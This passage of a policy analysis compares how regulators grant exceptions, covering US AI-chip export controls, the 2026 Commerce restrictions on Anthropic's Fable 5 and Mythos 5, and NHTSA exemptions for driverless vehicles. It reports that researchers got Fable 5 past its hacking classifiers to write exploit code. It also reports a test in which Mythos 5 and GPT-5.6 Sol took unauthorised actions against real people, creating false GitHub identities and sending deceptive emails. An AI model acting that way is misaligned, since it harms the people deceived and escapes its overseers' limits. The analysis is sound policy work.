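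The exception works differently for the United Arab Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, a separate licence requirement applies there unless BIS has already approved every party to the transaction. BIS therefore checks the companies themselves before the sale, wherever their headquarters are.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre may exceed the cap without a licence if it provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system. The rule defines such a system as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting the products, services or content a business offers its users. The tool must base its suggestions on what users do, what they have bought or the characteristics of the items. A system does not qualify if it is designed or used to generate new text, images, audio, video, software or other content, or if it contains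 a model that does. BIS says it excluded recommenders because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

The exclusion makes some sense, because a model that predicts which shoes a customer will buy is a poor tool for designing weapons, and requiring a licence for it would burden retailers and data centres for little benefit. But the exclusion uses the word "exclusively" twice, so a cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a language model at night doesn't qualify at all.

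The filing required to claim the exclusion is much less strict than the definition. According to Legal 500, whoever relies on the exclusion must send BIS a report stating the name of the restricted company, the aggregate TPP provided and the due diligence performed. The report doesn't have to show what software the chips are running, because the due diligence might include technical evidence but could also consist of the customer's written assurance that it only runs recommenders. The exclusion applies without BIS's prior approval, so BIS would have to find a false claim afterwards.

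The exclusion's definition describes software, but the cap applies to hardware. The chips that rank videos can also train a chatbot, and a customer can switch between the two uses without moving any servers. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, said the exclusion could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS implements it broadly. He was right to add that condition, since the wording itself is tight. Hardware methods for checking chip use might one day help, but the required report does not depend on them.

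ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the tracked overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs one of the world's biggest recommenders and also trains generative models. If it is the tenant, it could honestly claim the exclusion for part of its computing power, and BIS would have to decide how much.

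In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. Each additional 10 percentage points of the rented total that the rule stops puts China's frontier computing power a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If false recommender claims let through 30 percentage points, that delay would be more than three months shorter. ChinaTalk calls its figures on China's computing power illustrative, and the largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop in practice.

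Even honest applicants may struggle to tell which systems qualify. Generative recommenders, which NVIDIA's *Recommenders / Personalization* presents as a powerful new approach, use methods closer to those of language models. Such a system might generate a sequence of item numbers, each pointing to an existing video. It probably qualifies, because it would create no new content. A recommender that uses a language model to read product descriptions probably doesn't, because it contains a model designed to generate text, even if it never shows users any generated text. The first system is arguably the more worrying use of a large cluster, because training one gives engineers practice in much of what a language model requires.

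The rule contains another conflict. Katten found that under the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. If that is right, the exclusion is only a grace period for existing data centres. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten still recommends checking that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

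### Chip factories that cleared their own customers

A Chinese company can also get advanced chips by designing them and paying a foundry, or chip factory, abroad to make them. The foundry may not know what a design is for, and a separate firm often packages the finished chip. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) established a presumption that any advanced logic chip handled by a foundry or packager was a restricted data-centre chip.

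There were three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer could be one that BIS had approved or that counted as authorised. A foundry that packaged the chip itself could attest to the finished product's characteristics, mainly that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packager could make the same attestation. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this limit separated phone chips from powerful AI chips reasonably well, provided the attestation was true.

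The attestations were a form of self-certification, and the firms that signed them earned money from the orders they cleared. The EU's presumption for large models is harder to overcome, because a developer has to persuade the Commission and must comply while it waits for a decision.

The November rule removed both kinds of attestation for designers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or another country that needs licences for AI chips, including the five new ones. These designers generally need approved or authorised status instead. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. ChinaTalk describes the attestation route as closed, while Morrison Foerster describes it as narrowed. Both are accurate, because Chinese designers can no longer use it but designers in some other countries can.

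It is not known how far Chinese companies had abused the attestations, but ChinaTalk expects that foundries may discover more abuse as they look into their customers. Citing the *Financial Times*, the newsletter reports that TSMC and Samsung, the two largest contract chipmakers, have already begun to pause shipments in response to the change, both to ByteDance and Baidu and to phone makers such as Xiaomi. BIS will probably approve most phone chips eventually, so for now the pauses for phone makers are wrong refusals of the kind that prior approval tends to produce.

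Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers, though based in a friendly country, cannot count as authorised, so they face disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Designers elsewhere can get temporary relief by applying. BIS (2026) moved the closing date for applications to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. During that time, a designer can benefit from a claim that BIS hasn't finished checking.

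### Earlier designs

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with an exception for small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The buyer had to certify that it met the conditions and tell BIS when it reached the limit. JD Supra reports that any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, needed advance notice.

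WilmerHale compares this allowance with the new November cap, which is less than half as large. The gap is wider than those sizes suggest, because the allowance renewed every year. A buyer that used all of it for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s, while the cap limits what restricted customers can use at any one time and doesn't reset each year.

The diffusion rule's other main design relied on validated end users, companies that BIS would vet once and then allow to build data centres without a licence for each shipment. Companies with the broadest status would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied or partner countries. Concentrating the checks on a few large firms would have saved effort but made a mistake about any one of them more serious. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether either design would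 have worked.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales of advanced chips to China, which had been to refuse licences by default. Under the new policy, BIS (2026) considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies for this review.

An exporter may send a product to China only if the product's total computing power shipped there is at most half of what American customers receive, the buyer checks its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips. The laboratory test gives the firmest evidence because an outsider can measure a chip's speed, but it doesn't show what the buyer will do with the chip. The volume limit is also fairly easy to check against sales records, although most of those records belong to the exporter.

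Under this policy, a Chinese company's data centre in China could get case-by-case review, while BIS kept its presumption of refusal for the same company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. A House of Representatives disclosure in November revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly 1,500 times the new cap. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned every application without action. Because the sales needed prior approval, that was enough to stop them, and BIS did not have to prove anything about how the companies would have used the chips.

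A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have added on-site inspections. Inspectors can at least count the chips and check whether they are where the buyer said they would be, which paper certificates cannot prove.

### Megaspeed and the false end-use statement

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has become the main example of how these limits might fail. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, but this does not establish that the company diverted anything. According to press reports, Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. Even at $50,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 150,000 chips, nearly 200 times the cap.

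The more serious claims are still allegations. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. ChinaTalk says the revelations make it "abundantly clear" that computing power already leaks to Chinese firms through intermediaries, which goes further than the confirmed facts about Megaspeed. No false end-use statement by the company has become public, so the case can't yet show that such a statement got chips past the rules.

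An intermediary could still obtain chips by lying about its customers. Suppose it tells a chip supplier that they are game studios in Southeast Asia and provides matching contracts and ownership records. The supplier has asked the questions that BIS expects and has no reason to doubt the answers. It does not "know" of a restricted customer, so it needs no licence. The intermediary then rents the chips to a shell company that trains models for a firm in China. The intermediary has broken the rule, but the Chinese firm has its computing power, and BIS may learn of it only from an informant or a leak.

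The rule's presumption against data centres that withhold customer information does little here, because convincing forged information satisfies it. The exclusion for recommender systems has the same weakness, and a Chinese customer can exploit it with fewer lies, since it can give its real name and misstate only what it runs.

The threat of punishment could still deter some of this. BIS has warned that it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion. It is uncertain whether BIS will do so. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and ChinaTalk considers enforcement an open question.

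Evidence from outside the sale would make false statements riskier. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 2,000, that could mean the rest were idle or had been moved. But if all the chips were still there and running, the figures would look normal no matter who was renting them.

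## How were exceptions made when the release of frontier models was restricted?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two finished AI models, then made exceptions by letter. It first exempted the organisations on an unpublished list, and four days later lifted the restriction for everyone. Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from Anthropic, the company that wanted the exceptions. Earlier that month, a presidential order had set up a voluntary review of new models, but the government has also kept the details of that review secret.

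### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Anthropic was therefore limiting deployment and exempting chosen users before the government intervened.

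Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release.

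Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed their finding to the government. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement, which applied anywhere in the world and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

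Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. His letter gave no details of the evidence, and Anthropic said that officials had described the bypass to it only verbally. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets BIS tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, which is much quicker than writing a rule for a whole industry.

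Both grounds depend on treating remote use of a model as an export. BIS takes a similarly disputed position on rented chips, and the law firm Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that support the opposite view. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### The trusted partners of 26 June

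Two weeks later Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the exemption depends on who the user is, because officials can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

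The letter also removed the practical obstacle that had forced the shutdown. Anthropic could not tell whether a user was American, but under the exemption it only had to check which organisation held the account, which it could do.

The evidence behind the decision is mostly unknown. Lutnick cited significant progress in the talks, an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, and appropriate safeguards. He did not say what the safeguards were or who had tested them. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

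The annex is not public either, and accounts of who was on it differ. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that public benefit counted as well as identity. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions major companies and government agencies, while DW reports a small group of cybersecurity firms. All three descriptions could be accurate. Without the list or the criteria for it, a hospital or bank that was left out could not tell whether officials thought it was a risk or had never considered it. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time.

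Vetting users doesn't address what the model itself might do. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber classifiers switched off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A government testing institute is about as trustworthy as a user can be, so vetting the user would not have prevented these actions.

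### The withdrawal of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, so the trusted partners had needed their exemption for only four days. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, but Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations and coordinated with the government on adding more.

The case for bringing back Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has tried yet. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

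Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence in the case because CAISI is independent of Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded. It also applies the verdict to both the old and new safeguards. If CAISI thought the old ones were that strong, its tests don't explain why the department restricted the model on 12 June and released it on 30 June.

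Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with weaker models. Several of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere, which is close to the reasoning behind the EU code's relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already backed the company in an open letter.

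If Anthropic's results are right, the comparison is a good argument against the original order. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers had extracted. A more skilled attacker using the same technique might have got more out of Fable 5 than out of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but it doesn't publish the tests behind that statement.

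Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to find and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. No test of the model could have confirmed these commitments, because they concern the company's future conduct.

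Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic still meets them. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks the commitments or if circumstances change, and the letter provides no criteria, notice, hearing or appeal.

A common scale for jailbreaks would make such decisions easier to compare. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Jailbreaks would be scored on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily others could find them. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The draft does not yet set a score at which a government should withdraw a model or allow it back, and some of the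 companies writing it make models that it would be used to judge.

### The voluntary review before release

President Trump had signed the order that set up the review on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The text, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes three steps:

- Officials develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are "covered frontier models".
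- A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. A rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

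The first cases came before officials had finished the details of the process. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 even though it had cooperated with government testing of the model. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement, evidently OpenAI's, in which the developer said it had told the government who its first partners were. The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

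The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as confirming what its author had argued when Trump signed the order, that the review was really involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also considers the review voluntary in name only. They have a point, although the pressure comes from outside the order. A developer that skips the review breaks no rule, but it knows the Commerce Department can shut down its model with a letter.

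Officials finished the framework in August and went through it with selected companies at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials share the review and want models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access. If "employees" includes the developer's staff, as Nolan thinks, the review also restricts the company's internal use of its new model.

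The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download. The exclusion has a practical basis, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But Nolan points out that it also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some makers of open models are also unhappy with the exclusion, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

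The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In early November the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, promised that within a week or two a government task force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI labs (*US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, The Straits Times). Even a complete list of laws would not reveal the classified tests or the names of the trusted partners.

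This secrecy makes it hard to judge how the review has worked for models released since August. Unless the developer or an official announces the result, outsiders can't tell whether a new model passed the review, fell outside the definition or was never reviewed. The EU's missing list of systemic-risk models causes the same difficulty.

A separate White House accord may lead to some outside checking. Its six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' role does not include deciding who gets early access to a model.

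### OpenAI's two levels of access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has also split access to a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while vetted users get fuller access. Anthropic split access in much the same way between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Each level of access needs its own evidence. The public version's safety depends on the model refusing harmful requests, so a useful test measures how often those refusals fail under sustained attack by skilled outsiders. For the vetted level, OpenAI has to know who the customer is, what it will use the model for and who else can access its account. A criminal could pose as a security firm, just as a chip buyer can lie about who rents its chips.

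A model developer is better placed than a chip supplier to catch such a lie. It usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can examine suspicious requests and cut off a customer immediately. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. However, the developer is policing customers who pay it. Reddie argues that governments increasingly rely on AI companies as gatekeepers, though the companies' commercial incentives may not match the public's interests.

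### Speed and secrecy against published rules

The main argument for discretionary exceptions is speed. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, attackers could have used it throughout a months-long public consultation. Discretion also made it faster to ease restrictions, since Lutnick could restore defenders' access after two weeks without waiting for a new regulation.

Officials can also use secret information. They may know which foreign services are trying to get a model, and they can keep their tests secret, which makes it hard for developers to train a model to pass them. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he has introduced a bill to make NSA review mandatory.

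The main objection is that officials with no published standard can favour or punish particular companies. Anthropic has reason to suspect punishment. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. In September Lutnick said that the Trump administration now trusted the company. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", which sounds more like a judgement of the company's obedience than of its safeguards.

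There is also evidence that politics didn't affect the decision. The administration maintains that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic was also not the only target, since OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. The public record doesn't settle the question, but published criteria would at least have let outsiders compare how the government treated the two companies.

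Favouritism could also be less deliberate. Only companies that attended the invitation-only August meetings know what the framework contains. Trusted partners can use a powerful new model to find and repair their own vulnerabilities before their competitors get access to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, calls the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

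The need to act quickly is a much stronger argument for the first shutdown than for the exceptions. By 26 June the models had been offline for two weeks, and the department had time to publish its criteria, its reasons and any test results that were not secret. It could have withheld sensitive names and still explained how an organisation qualified for the list.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control that applies to every developer once it has identified the technical features that worry it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and asks Congress to create a legal power to block dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power and a published review by an independent evaluator. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending,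 so smaller developers would be exempt however capable their models were.

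## What must a maker of driverless vehicles prove to win an exemption?

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals must prove that the vehicles are at least as safe overall as those that meet every federal standard, and that exempting them is in the public interest. It does not have to prove that the computer drives as well as a person. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which decides on exemptions, must publish each application, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. This process is far more open than the Commerce Department's was when it made exceptions for Anthropic's models. An exemption also limits deployment, because on most grounds it covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

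### The standards and the four grounds

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, so NHTSA normally judges a design before sale only if the maker asks for an exemption.

The standards require equipment that a human driver needs, such as mirrors and a brake pedal, but they don't ban automated driving. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses modified Jaguars that keep their ordinary controls, so it needs no exemption for missing ones.

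NHTSA grants exemptions under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, issued in July 2026, describes four grounds:

| Ground | What the maker must show | Vehicles a year | Production period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Complying would cause substantial hardship, and the maker tried in good faith to comply | No 2,500 cap, but open only to makers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
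| New safety feature | The feature is innovative and at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | Emissions are well below the legal limit, and safety is not unreasonably lower | 2,500 | 2 years |
| Equivalent overall safety | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 | 2 years |

A small robotaxi company that deliberately designed a vehicle without a brake pedal would struggle to use the hardship ground, because it would have to show that it had tried to comply. Most robotaxis are electric, and the low-emission ground has the loosest safety test because it allows some loss of safety. Even so, the main ground for driverless vehicles has been equivalent overall safety. This resembles the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, except that the maker compares its vehicle with one that meets published standards rather than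 with an earlier product.

An applicant on this ground must describe in detail how its vehicle differs from a compliant one and list any safety features that the standards don't require. It must also supply test results showing how far the vehicle falls short of the standard, and others showing that its overall safety is higher than compliance would achieve. For example, a maker that has left out the brake pedal might have the computer apply the brakes at a set speed, measure the stopping distance and compare it with that of a car with a pedal. An applicant may add a description of its engineering methods or an independent assessment, but NHTSA does not require either.

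The applicant must also show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling the vehicle. This is easy to show, because NHTSA will accept the applicant's statement that it would, with an explanation of how the vehicle departs from the standards and why it is equally safe.

Whichever ground it applies under, the maker has to explain why the exemption would serve the public interest. The reasons can concern safety, innovation, the environment, jobs or access for disabled people. This requirement is much less exact than a limit on stopping distance, and it lets NHTSA consider matters that the equipment standards leave out.

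### Comments, conditions and expiry

NHTSA puts the application in a public file, with confidential business information removed, and asks for comments before it decides. Anyone who knowingly submits false information faces civil and criminal penalties. If NHTSA refuses, the maker can apply again with new evidence or arguments.

NHTSA can attach any conditions it considers appropriate to an exemption. Since 2025 it has been moving towards "operational authorizations", which set out where and how the vehicles may run. NHTSA can change these later. For example, a maker might start in one city and then ask to add another, or to drop a restriction once its software improves. NHTSA publishes each authorization, but the guidance doesn't promise a new round of public comment before a change, so people who commented on a small service in Las Vegas may have no say when it expands.

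The two-year limit applies to production, so a vehicle built in the last month of an exemption can stay on the road afterwards, though it remains subject to the exemption's conditions for the rest of its life. If the maker submits a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. A slow decision therefore gives a renewing maker more time under its existing exemption, while a first-time applicant has to wait without one.

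NHTSA can end or change an exemption that is no longer in the public interest, or that it granted because of false or misleading information. Any interested person can ask it to do so.

Applicants must promise to sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any twelve-month period. A robotaxi company usually keeps its vehicles and sells rides, so the promise, read literally, would not limit it. NHTSA therefore interprets the cap to include vehicles that a company makes for paid use on public roads as well as those it sells.

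### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro, a Californian start-up, won the first exemption for commercial use of an automated vehicle of its kind. It applied on 23 October 2018 for the R2X, an electric delivery robot with a top speed of 25 miles per hour (Hogan Lovells, 2020). NHTSA announced its approval on 6 February 2020, more than 15 months later. The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020).

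NHTSA exempted Nuro's R2X from three requirements of the standard for low-speed vehicles: mirrors, a windshield of approved glass, and a limit on how long the rear camera's image can stay on. Nuro had asked for a broader waiver of the camera rules, but NHTSA waived only the time limit and some test procedures that did not suit the vehicle. The time limit is presumably meant to keep the image from distracting a driver who is moving forward, a concern that does not apply to a computer.

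The R2X had no seats, which made Nuro's case much easier. Approved windshield glass protects the people behind it, and mirrors help a driver to see. NHTSA quoted the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, as saying that such features "no longer make sense" with nobody on board. Because the R2X carried no passengers, Nuro did not need crash tests to show that they would be as safe as those in an ordinary vehicle. It still had to consider people outside, and the R2X was smaller, lower and narrower than conventional vehicles.

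NHTSA accepted two grounds for Nuro's exemption, low emissions and equivalent overall safety. It noted in the decision that Nuro had already built the R1, which seemed to be a compliant version of the same vehicle. A maker can evidently meet the requirement that compliance would prevent a sale even if it is able to build a compliant vehicle.

A robot that weighs as much as a car can still hit a pedestrian. To address this risk, NHTSA made the exemption conditional on Nuro reporting how its vehicles operated, including the automated driving system, and doing outreach in the communities where it used the vehicles.

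### The Cruise Origin

General Motors could not base its petition on the vehicle being empty, because its subsidiary Cruise had designed the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, to carry passengers. GM petitioned NHTSA in February 2022 and gave up the vehicle in July 2024, citing cost and regulatory uncertainty about its unusual design. It withdrew the petition before NHTSA ruled on it. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* confirms that Cruise never received the exemption.

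NHTSA never decided whether the Origin was as safe as a compliant vehicle, but the case shows how requiring prior approval can stop a product without a refusal. GM waited about 29 months, nearly twice as long as Nuro. Cruise had other serious troubles by then, including an October 2023 accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, so the delay doesn't fully explain the Origin's failure. NHTSA has since acknowledged that it designed the Part 555 process for conventional vehicles and that the process handles automated ones too slowly, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

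### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors, met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. The exemption covered specific vehicles and did not allow Zoox to charge for rides. Just Auto reports that Zoox also had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards.

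On 22 August 2025 Zoox applied under Part 555 for permission to run a paid service with up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It submitted nine appendices to support its safety case, and NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, the automated driving system and the company's operations. The public comment period ran from 11 March to 10 April 2026 and drew 120 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). Commenters could see only redacted versions of the evidence because Zoox had claimed confidentiality for parts of it.

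Cyclists, disability groups and road-safety organisations were among the petition's supporters, while transport unions opposed it, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026). TTD (2026), a federation of those unions, asked NHTSA to set strict terms if it approved the petition. TTD wanted NHTSA to approve in advance any change to the conditions in which the vehicles could drive, and to collect data on malfunctions and every remote intervention by a human.

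NHTSA approved Zoox's application on 30 July 2026, a little over 11 months after Zoox filed it. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards (NHTSA, 2026). They concern defrosters, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. The exemption is narrower than this list suggests, because it doesn't waive the standards entirely. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* explains that the crash-protection waiver, for example, concerns where airbag warning labels go.

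The conditions reach well beyond these parts. Baker Donelson describes several:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the automated driving system disengages.
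- After a crash it must hand over data, video and police reports within set periods.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

The federal exemption doesn't replace state permits. Levin reports that Zoox planned to charge fares in Las Vegas from August, but still needed permits from two agencies to do so in California.

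### A missing pedal and a safe driver

Zoox's supporters and critics often argue about different questions. One is whether leaving out a part, such as a mirror or a pedal, does any harm in a vehicle that no person drives. Another is whether the computer drives safely. Part 555 tests the effect of leaving out the part, using measurements and a published comparison, before the vehicle goes into service, but it has no comparable test of the computer's driving.

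In its Zoox decision, NHTSA said "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). NHTSA added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption. An ordinary car complies with the standards however well its owner drives, so a comparison with a compliant car sets no standard for how well a driverless vehicle must drive.

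The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was a modified Chevrolet Bolt with a steering wheel and pedals, so it did not need the exemption that GM was seeking for the Origin. If Cruise had put the same driving software into both vehicles, federal law would have required an exemption application only for the Origin, even though the software was the greater danger in both.

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. She and NHTSA could both be right, because the agency's finding of equivalent safety concerns only the vehicle.

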